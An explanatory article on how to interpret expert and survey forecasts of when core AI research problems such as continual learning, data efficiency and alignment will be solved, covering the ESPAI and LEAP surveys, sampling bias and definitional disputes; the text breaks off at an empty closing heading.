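# Expert forecasts of when core AI research problems will be solved, and how to read them

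## What is being forecast, and in what form

Forecasts of AI research progress are estimates of how likely researchers are to solve a given problem, or build a given kind of system, by a given date. The best-known forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match a person across most kinds of mental work. Others are about a single basic problem, such as whether an AI system will be able to keep learning after its developer has released it. Research groups, forecasting institutes and government bodies collect these estimates from AI researchers, people with a good forecasting record, and sometimes the public. Readers usually see the results as one line, such as "30% within five years" or "50% by 2040", without most of the context.

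### What makes a problem fundamental

Most flaws in current AI systems are not worth forecasting. If a chatbot writes poor Welsh, for example, its developer can add Welsh text to the training data and expect an improvement. For harder problems, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) offers a workable test: a problem is worth including if every plausible AGI would need it solved. Learning from limited data meets this test because, on most tasks, current systems need several orders of magnitude more experience than a person does. Continual learning also meets it, because a person can learn to drive without forgetting how to cook, whereas a system trained on one task after another typically loses its ability to do the earlier ones, and the known remedies are partial.

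Some people use a stricter test, on which a problem is fundamental only if more data and computing power will not solve it. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six such problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made no progress on any of them. But nobody can apply the stricter test in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes whether scaling up existing methods will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and the evidence it considers most informative would come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. The looser test suits a reader of forecasts better, since a forecast of when a problem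 will be solved usually leaves open how.

The most useful list comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute and held a workshop, and came out with eight limitations that separate current systems from AI able to automate most cognitive labour. The institute's public summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), describes six:

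- Tasks that are hard to verify. A program can check a calculation or a piece of code, and developers can turn that check into a reward during training. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one decision.
- Tasks that take a person a long time. The system has to stay on course for hours, days or weeks and correct itself on the way.
- Messy environments, with other people, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. When Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, the business did not turn a profit.
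- Reliability. Systems sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and over a long task small errors compound: a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.
- Adaptability, or learning on the job. Continual learning belongs here, and some interviewees thought AGI impossible without it.
- Original insight. Attempts to build systems that write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or chased uninteresting ones.

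The list is from October 2025, and parts of it are out of date. AISI wrote that people kept an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours, and cited research by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the length of software task that models can complete doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has since put the doubling time at 89 days for the period after 2024, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that METR's tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. On original insight, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds that the strong claim that AI only reproduces existing knowledge has become harder to maintain. There has been less change in continual learning, and the same paper cites the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that it remains an important research goal. *Faster AI,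 Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that people still have an advantage in efficient learning, genuine novelty and long tasks at high reliability, but that this advantage is shrinking. Some of its evidence is from 2024.

AISI found significant advances in every category it studied, which directly contradicts the forum post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, supports a position in between on reliability. It describes recent improvements, but also systems that invent citations and do worse at maths problems when someone inserts irrelevant information. The post's claim of "no progress" looks too strong, though its author could reply that better performance is not progress on the underlying problem. That reply will be hard to rule out until someone defines what would count as a solution.

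Some of these problems are also very old. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) lists seven abilities that a working model of an intelligent system should have. They include coping with complex and ill-structured environments, recovering from error, and learning from past failures and successes, all of which closely resemble problems on the AISI list. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, thought that going to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a computer than going to the Moon and back. He also reported that each of the seven abilities already existed in some experimental system, so a forecaster in 1973 could reasonably have claimed that laboratories had solved all seven. A problem that outlasts several generations of technique can fairly be called fundamental.

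Two more problems belong with these, although AISI's summary gives neither a heading. One is getting AI to explain its decisions truthfully. Developers understand how to train a deep learning model, but the internal process behind a particular prediction can be very difficult to dissect, according to *Exploration 5.1*, an Oregon State University course text. A language model will readily give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced it. The other is alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what people intend. Researchers plainly regard it as open, given that AISI announced funding for 60 alignment research projects in February 2026.

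Solving a fundamental problem is different from reaching a benchmark score, because a system can answer every item on a fixed test correctly while the underlying problem stays open. Continual learning is hard to measure even with a good benchmark, since most tests examine a system frozen at one moment. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* for following a system as it adapts. Solving a fundamental problem is also different from reaching general human-level AI, which requires many abilities, only some of which would come from solving any one problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides these abilities into ten cognitive domains. Using that framework, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The gain came mainly from images, audio, mathematics and the amount of text the model can take in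 at once, and continual learning was still among the biggest challenges left.

Readers can use this to check forecasts for consistency. If AGI presupposes continual learning, a forecaster cannot coherently give AGI by 2040 a higher probability than continual learning by 2040. The check does not apply to alignment or truthful explanation. A very capable system could exist without either, which is what worries people, so a forecaster may consistently expect AGI by 2040 and no solution to alignment by then.

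### The forecast as a curve

A single date, such as 2040, leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when a problem will be solved. A fuller forecast gives, for each future date, the probability that researchers will have solved the problem by then. If T is the unknown date of the solution, the forecast is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The curve of F(t) never falls, because a problem solved by 2035 is also solved by 2040.

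Here is an invented example. At the end of 2026 one forecaster gives these probabilities for continual learning:

| By the end of | Probability of a solution by then |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2035 | 41% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2100 | 85% |

The probability of a solution within five years is the curve's value at the end of 2031, five years after the forecast, which is 30%. A solution becomes as likely as not when the curve reaches 50%, in 2040. "30% within five years" and "50% by 2040" are therefore two points on the same curve, even though they sound like the views of two people, one hopeful and one cautious.

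The chance that the solution arrives after 2031 but no later than 2040 is 50 minus 30, or 20%. The curve climbs nine points in the five years to the end of 2040, an average of under two points a year, so "50% by 2040" gives little reason to expect the solution in 2040 itself. The curve reaches only 85% by 2100, which leaves a 15% chance that the solution comes later or never.

Hardly anyone fills in a whole table like this. A survey asks for a few points, and the analyst fits a curve through them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of various kinds of automation. For a single broadly capable system that could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, the median answers were 15, 32.5 and 60 years. They fitted each person's three answers to a gamma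 distribution, a standard family of smooth curves for waiting times. The probabilities between and beyond those three points come from the choice of that family. A gamma curve always climbs to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the automation never happens. Yet 15 of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never".

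### Four spreads that look alike

Published forecasts nearly always come with a range, and the range can mean four quite different things.

A probability band is a range of probabilities for one event by one date, such as "10 to 40% within five years". A single probability expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, and a band also expresses uncertainty about which probability to give. The ends of the band need a label because they could reflect one person's uncertainty or the lowest and highest figures that a panel's chair thought defensible.

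A date interval is a range of years from one person's forecast. The forecaster in the table reaches 25% in 2030 and 75% in 2060, so their 25% to 75% interval is 2030 to 2060. On a graph of the curve, a date interval runs horizontally between two dates, while a probability band runs vertically above one date. The choice of levels matters a good deal, because the same forecaster, asked for an interval from 10% to 90%, could not name an upper end before 2100.

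Disagreement is the spread between different people's forecasts, and it is separate from how uncertain each person is. If a hundred people all submit the table above, they agree perfectly, but each is still unsure by thirty years. Two people can also be forty years apart when each is certain to within five years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on a survey by Toby Walsh that found disagreement between groups. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2065 among AI conference authors, 2061 among a robotics group, and 2039 among readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

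The confidence interval around an aggregate forecast (one probability curve computed from many people's answers) shows how much the aggregate might have changed if the survey had reached different people of the same kind. It causes the most trouble because it is easily mistaken for a range of uncertainty about the future. For a simple average, its width depends on the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the number of people. Suppose the average answer for "within five years" is 30% and s is 25 percentage points. With 100 respondents, the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 35%. With 2,500 respondents, it runs from about 29% to 31%. The interval is narrower only because there are more respondents, who still disagree as much as before, with s at 25 points.

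Gruetzemacher and colleagues computed their 95% intervals by bootstrapping: they drew 10,000 new random samples from the answers they had collected and measured how much the aggregate curve varied. Like the formula, this method cannot account for people who never replied or show whether the average opinion is right. An interval of "29 to 31%" therefore means that the average was estimated precisely, not that the experts are nearly certain about the future.

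### Where the numbers come from

An elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state their uncertainty as numbers. A mass survey puts the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, usually once. It reveals disagreement well, but many of the people approached do not finish. For example, of the 406 conference attendees who gave Gruetzemacher and colleagues an email address, 164 completed the questionnaire. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so as long as its members stay, a change in the answers reflects changed minds rather than a changed sample.

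Interviews bring out experts' reasons, but often produce no curve. They also reach fewer people, so the choice of interviewees matters greatly. AISI mostly interviewed experts who believe that scaling up language models will be enough for AGI, and warned readers not to take its findings as the full spectrum of opinion. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities on public questions, revise them when they like and build up a record of accuracy as questions close. The last source is individual public statements, made in interviews, essays or posts. These reach the most people but contain the least information. They often give a single date with no probability or, like Hassabis's remark on continual learning, name a problem without a date.

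Michie published an early poll, taken in 1972, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and conceded that subjective opinion was all anyone had to go on. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on the question for the next three decades. Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gathered 170 responses from four groups, with a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 responses. That was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the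 research group AI Impacts repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has since introduced a standing panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with proven accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments).

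## Who has been asked, and what they answered

ESPAI is the survey newspaper readers are most likely to have come across. The paper on its first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that science continues without a major disruption.

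### Four rounds of ESPAI

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 they drew on two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how they found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the names on their list. They count answers equally whatever the author's specialty, so the answer of a doctoral student who helped with one paper on medical images counts as much as that of someone who has worked on continual learning for twenty years.

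| Round | Venues | Responses | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 2042 | 18 |

The response figures are for each survey as a whole, but most questions go to a random subset of respondents, so the 2047 date is based on answers from 1,714 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that covered the results when they came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round, a difference too small to matter.

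The year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers also tripled the number of venues in that time, so the earlier date could have come from new people. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing researchers from the two original conferences with those from the four added venues. Their HLMI dates differed by only about three months, which indicates that researchers had changed their minds. Grace and colleagues also ran a significance test on the respondents who had named a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and found that the 2023 group expected to wait about 12 years less than the 2022 group, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17 years.

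The evidence for the further five-year drop in 2024 is weaker. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. The organisers discarded 23% of the replies, leaving 1,580, because they had invited those people by mistake. In 2023 they had removed only unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell for later years. For the latest ESPAI estimate, 2042 is still the figure to use, but some of the five-year drop could come from the change in whose answers counted.

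The forecast year for a 10% chance of HLMI has hardly moved. It was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. So the claim that AI researchers' timelines are shrinking holds for the 50% year between 2016 and 2023, but not for the 10% year.

These dates describe an average curve, and individual answers lie far to either side of it. Respondents seem only partly aware of how widely they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and only 10% a lot.

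### Milestones that stand in for research problems

HLMI requires so many abilities at once that its forecast date is of little use for predicting when any single problem will be solved. The 2023 questionnaire also covered 39 narrower tasks and four occupations, and a few of these can serve as proxies for problems that researchers regard as fundamental. Each respondent saw four of the tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year of choosing to try.

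| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Date of an even chance, 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-efficient Atari play | Beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no built-in knowledge of the game | By about 2028 |
| Replicating a paper | Reproduce a study from a leading machine learning conference without further human input | After 2033 |
| Writing a paper | Take a research question of one sentence, run a study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference | After 2033, and later than replication |
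| Working as an AI researcher | Do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than a person | Between 2047 and 2116 |

Grace and colleagues give exact years for only a few milestones and plot the rest, so the dates in the table are limits inferred from the plotted order. For example, Atari play falls between building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model. Both were given at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028, so Atari play must have been too.

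The Atari milestone is about learning from limited data. The first deep learning system to play these games well beat professional testers at 47% of them, but it needed hundreds of hours of play. The milestone allows twenty minutes, which is several hundred times less. Respondents expected AI to reach it long before AI could do research unaided. This forecast is informative but limited, because Atari games are a small, well-studied part of the problem, and a system that learns them quickly may still need enormous amounts of data for other tasks.

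The last row, on the job of AI researcher, is inconsistent with the answers about HLMI. A machine that can do every task better than a person can also do an AI researcher's tasks, so the HLMI answers imply at least a 50% chance that this job will be automatable by 2047. Respondents asked about the occupation itself gave a later date for a 50% chance. They were a different random group, and their questions led up to one about full automation of labor, for which the 50% date in the 2023 survey was 2116. ESPAI therefore contains two dates, decades apart, for when respondents expect AI to take over AI research, and there is reason to be suspicious of anyone who quotes only one.

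Respondents may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by natural and social scientists (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Perhaps AI researchers know better than anyone how hard research is to automate, or perhaps people in every profession see the subtleties of their own job and miss those of others. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the expected wait until AI could do an AI researcher's job fell by about 22 years among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. Of the four occupations, AI researcher was also the only one with an earlier forecast date than in 2016; the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later.

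Forecasts for narrower tasks also moved in both directions. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year. But of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 and only three had earlier ones, even though the forecast for HLMI moved earlier over the same period. It is therefore risky to apply a shift in the HLMI forecast to continual learning or any other single problem.

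One ESPAI question draws more on what researchers know first-hand. It asks which area of AI they have worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. The organisers then extrapolate linearly, so if an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance takes 25. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years to human level, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI. This method probably overestimates the time, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said the first half. But "human level" in one area could mean quite different things to different people, and the median respondent had only five years of experience to extrapolate from.

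For alignment, the survey has no date at all. Respondents instead read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A system that optimises some quantities will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result can be very bad even though the system did exactly what they asked. AI Impacts reports how 1,274 respondents in 2023 compared this problem with other problems in AI:

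| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| Much harder | 21% |
| Harder | 36% |
| As hard | 30% |
| Easier | 10% |
| Much easier | 3% |

In total, 57% of respondents rated alignment harder than other problems in AI, and 13% rated it easier. This doesn't necessarily mean it will be solved later, because the date of a solution also depends on effort, and "other problems in AI" covers everything from trivial flaws to continual learning. Respondents were lukewarm about prioritizing alignment, with only 31% considering it more valuable to work on today than other problems and 30% considering it less valuable. Their answers do count against any forecast that assumes alignment will be solved automatically as systems improve. Also, only a fifth thought it likely that users would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of typical leading systems in 2028.

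### Panels, interviews and a small poll

"Expert" has a wider meaning in LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists as the experts surveyed each month. Many of the questions are about AI's effects on society. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median LEAP expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. An economist may have a lot to contribute to that question but very little to one about continual learning.

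In the April and May 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much closer to a research problem, which was when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success. The median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The question is relevant to two of the AISI limitations, long tasks and reliability, but only in software, where a program can often check the result.

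The superforecasters gave the earliest date on this question, although people sometimes treat them as a check on experts who are too excited about their own field. The public's later date fits a wider pattern. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

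Grace and colleagues also compared their survey's date of 2047 with outside forecasts. In 2023, the median on Metaculus was 2039, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043. By 2025, the Metaculus median had fallen to 2031. Some of these forecasts are about AGI and others about AI that transforms the economy, which partly explains the gaps between them. Even so, both 2023 forecasts were earlier than the survey's, in line with LEAP's result on software tasks.

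*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from 2025 with researchers at AI laboratories and universities. The interviews covered whether AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development, which 20 of the 25 named as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees largely agreed that systems would get better at coding, then at mathematics, then at AI development itself, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged after that point, and laboratory and academic researchers were split.

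With 25 people, that split depends on how many of each kind the interviewers happened to recruit. The interviewees were not chosen at random, so "20 of 25" does not mean that 80% of AI researchers hold the view. The agreement about the sequence of steps is more useful because it comes from people who disagree about how the sequence ends. Readers can watch for those steps, but the agreement does not show when they will happen.

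In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers on whether a fundamental problem stands in the way of AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval around 52.4% runs from about 43% to 62%, so it is unclear whether a majority of such authors think a discovery is needed.

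The same respondents' dates are surprisingly early. Some 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, at least 18% of the respondents must have given both that answer and a date within five years or already past. Some of them presumably expect the discovery soon, and others may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Either way, many researchers who say AGI needs a breakthrough do not think it is a long way off, so a reader can't infer a late date from that answer.

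### Who did not answer

In 2023, 15% of the people invited to take the ESPAI survey responded. If half of those respondents expect HLMI before a given year, the share of all invited authors who expect it before then could be anywhere from 7.5% (if no non-respondents agree) to 92.5% (if they all do). At the 2024 response rate of 10%, the range is 5% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone cannot rule them out, and neither can a larger sample with the same response rate. The survey's value therefore depends on evidence that respondents resemble non-respondents.

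A low response rate is normal for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that the organisers did a competent job, and they took more trouble than most. They tested a $50 payment on a pilot group, found that it raised participation substantially and offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. They described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to join or stay away.

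Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Several groups turned out to be under-represented:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about one in ten of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited author.
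- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

A missing group only distorts the result if its members would have answered differently. The researchers found no significant link between most of these characteristics and HLMI dates. That is somewhat reassuring, but some of the tests were small. For instance, the comparison by citations split 229 people into four groups of between 53 and 63. Comparing groups of that size would reveal a huge difference between highly cited and little-cited researchers, but could easily miss a difference of several years.

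The clear exception is where people took their first degree. Respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in 2016 and 2022 they had also given earlier dates than those who studied in North America. In 2023, 624 of the 1,609 respondents in the comparison, or 39%, had a first degree from Asia. If such people were only 84% as likely to respond, their true share of the invited authors is about 46%. Adding seven percentage points of people whose dates are 11 years earlier moves the average by roughly 0.8 years. The imbalance therefore makes ESPAI's date slightly too late, but the effect is tiny compared with the other uncertainties. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference in opinion, and it means that a survey of one country's researchers should not be used to represent the whole field.

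Critics of ESPAI have mostly worried that people who think a lot about advanced AI are more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. Its best reply is that people who had hardly thought about the social impact of advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That reply is about risk, though, and does not directly settle whether the dates are biased. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if every one of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them all would lower the average probability for 2047 only from 50% to 46%, so enthusiasts for the topic can't be responsible for much of the result.

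The most important gap is at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI researchers think people at these companies are probably under-represented, because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. Someone who builds the largest models but hasn't published there in the past year isn't invited, so payments and reminders can't close the gap. The gap has also grown over the life of the survey, which makes the early and late rounds less comparable than their nearly identical questions suggest. Including these people would probably make ESPAI's dates earlier, since the companies' leaders expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert. But staff may not share their leaders' expectations, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

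*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent optimists, because people tend to go into the field believing that AI will work. Even a perfect response rate would not remove this bias, since sceptics who chose another career would not be invited. The shortage of company researchers biases the results in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to think that the two biases cancel out.

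In interviews, by contrast, the interviewer chooses people for their views or knowledge. Most of AISI's interviewees expect scaling to succeed, so their answers can't show what the field as a whole thinks. The choice has an advantage for AISI's purpose, because when these people name continual learning or original insight as an obstacle, they are admitting something that counts against their own view. Their optimism about how soon the obstacles will be overcome deserves much less weight than that admission.

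Public statements by company leaders are the least controlled of these forecasts, because the leaders choose whether to make one, when to make it and how vague to be. Early dates help a company raise money and attract staff, so one would expect to hear confident predictions of imminent success whether or not they were justified. A leader who says that a problem remains unsolved, or that a product will be late, gives up some of that benefit. Such admissions therefore deserve more weight than the predictions, though they can also serve the company's interests, for instance when it wants funding to work on the problem it describes.

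### What each group is in a position to know

Academic researchers know in detail which methods in their own area have stalled, which results don't replicate, and how much of an apparent advance comes from an easier test. ESPAI surveys thousands of these researchers, but mostly about problems outside their own area, because it assigns tasks at random. Random assignment keeps the answers representative of the whole sample, but it also means that the 250 or so estimates for sample-efficient Atari play come mostly from people who have never worked on sample efficiency. We would learn more about the technical obstacles to continual learning from the forecasts of thirty people who work on it, but their hopes for their own research would be more likely to bias those forecasts.

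Company researchers know how their next model is doing in training, which is a better guide to the next year or two than anything published. They also know which ideas their company has tried and dropped, which outsiders seldom learn because failures rarely become papers. This advantage may grow. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, academics, superforecasters and the public will base their forecasts on models a generation or more behind. Inside knowledge is much less clearly useful for a forecast about 2045, since nobody has seen those systems.

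Superforecasters have to rely on public information about AI, but they have practice at forecasting. They have made many predictions, found out which were wrong, and learned how often the events they rate 20% likely happen. Most AI researchers have never had that feedback. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast their own field badly. Forecasting skill matters most when the question is clear and there are past cases to compare it with, such as the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete. It helps less with a problem like truthful explanation, where there is hardly any trend to extend.

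Economists and technologists know how long a technology that works in the laboratory takes to become cheap and common. This matters for forecasts of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better, but it has almost no bearing on whether a research problem has a solution. Members of the public know what AI does in their own jobs, and often how it fails there. Their later dates may partly reflect that experience, but they may equally reflect use of older, free chatbots. For a forecast about a basic research problem, the public's answers are best used as a comparison. If experts give the same date as the public, they probably haven't drawn on their expertise.

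## Deciding what would count as a solution

Two people can expect the same future and still give different dates for when a problem will be solved, because they would accept different things as a solution. A reader comparing dates therefore has to look first for the resolution criterion, the rule that settles whether the forecast event has happened. Surveys usually include one, though it is often loose, while people on podcasts almost never give one. Continual learning is a good example because several well-known people have given dates for it, but few of them meant the same thing by it.

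### A survey of ten researchers

In 2026 the writers of an online series about continual learning sent a questionnaire to AI safety researchers. They counted an AI agent as an effective continual learner "to the extent that" it meets three conditions:

- It keeps updating while people are using it, and the updates last.
- It learns new capabilities efficiently from those updates.
- It does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

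The first condition excludes a chatbot that learns a user's preferences during a conversation but loses them when the conversation ends. The second excludes a system that needs thousands of corrections to stop making one mistake, and the third excludes the usual result of training a network on one task after another. But the phrase "to the extent that" makes the definition a matter of degree, and the organisers didn't specify what degree would count as solving the problem.

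Everyone who rated the definition gave it at least 5 out of 10, but the comments show that people read it differently. Two respondents argued that it seemed to require changes to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and so excluded a model that writes instructions for its own later use. Another thought it was not rigorous enough to support a prediction.

Seven people gave a probability that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent who answered 40% added that the figure would be about 65% if the question also counted working prototypes kept out of general use by cost, reliability or security problems. The difference implies about a 25% chance that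 in three years a working prototype will exist but most people won't be able to use one. Either figure could be quoted accurately as this respondent's forecast, depending on which definition is used.

Only ten people replied to the survey, one of whom asked the organisers not to present their answers, and the organisers themselves called the survey fairly low-effort. Even if the seven forecasters were a random sample of AI safety researchers, which they were not, the 95% interval for the share of researchers who put the probability below 50% would run from about 29% to 96%. The survey is therefore almost no evidence of what the field expects. Its value is in the comments, where respondents explain which words they had trouble interpreting. Surveys of thousands rarely collect such explanations, though their respondents presumably have trouble just as often.

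### Five public forecasts

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | June 2025 | AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work | Even chance by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | June 2025 | The same | Even chance by the end of 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | Agents overcome a list of weaknesses that includes continual learning | About a decade |
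| Sholto Douglas, AI researcher | December 2025 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | Probably in 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | February 2026 | Saved skills and context turn out to be good enough | Clear within the year |

The five people's dates run from 2026 to about 2035. Only Patel and Kokotajlo were answering the same question, so the range doesn't necessarily reflect a huge disagreement about the future of AI.

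Kokotajlo was replying to Patel and used Patel's event, so the gap between 2028 and 2032 is entirely a disagreement about what will happen, not about definitions. He argues that once AI outperforms the best human programmers, research on algorithms will speed up, and advances that seem to belong in 2032 will arrive by the end of 2028. To choose between the two forecasts, a reader needs evidence on how much automated coding speeds up research.

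Karpathy's decade, by contrast, covers everything that keeps AI agents from working like a colleague, including their poor handling of images and their inability to use a computer properly. His estimate therefore depends on whichever problem takes longest to solve. He may well expect continual learning much sooner than 2035, so it would be misleading to quote that year as his forecast for it.

Mowshowitz's forecast depends heavily on what counts as a solution. A "skill", in his sense, is a set of written instructions that a model can save and reread later, and "context" is the text available to it while it works. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, described the approach in the same month. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would look through his earlier projects, find that a dataset had caused trouble two months before, and plan around the problem. Ball struggled to see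 why this was not on-the-job learning.

Ball's example gets a mixed result under the survey's definition. It meets the first condition because the saved files last, unless one insists on changed weights. It meets the third because a model whose weights stay fixed can't lose what it learned in training. The second is doubtful. A note about a troublesome dataset records a fact, but it is much less clear that a folder of notes could turn a mediocre video editor into a good one. That is Patel's own test: after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply as a person would. He doesn't mind where the system keeps this knowledge, so he and Mowshowitz disagree partly about how far notes can take a system and partly about how good is good enough. The disagreement about how good is good enough looks larger. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher,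 held both positions in August 2025, when he said that language models will certainly learn continually but won't do it the way people do.

Two of the five forecasts are nearly due. Douglas's is due at the end of December 2026. It will almost certainly fail by Patel's standard, since *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found that people still learn more efficiently than AI. But Douglas said only that the solution would be satisfying, not to whom, and coding agents that consult their own notes already satisfy some people. Mowshowitz expected it to become clear "within the year" that such methods are enough. If he meant twelve months, his forecast runs a couple of months past Douglas's. The Cybernews poll suggests that much of the field is not convinced, although the respondents who thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery may have had a different problem in mind. The forecasts by Kokotajlo,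 Patel and Karpathy are still open.

### Demonstrations, benchmarks and adoption

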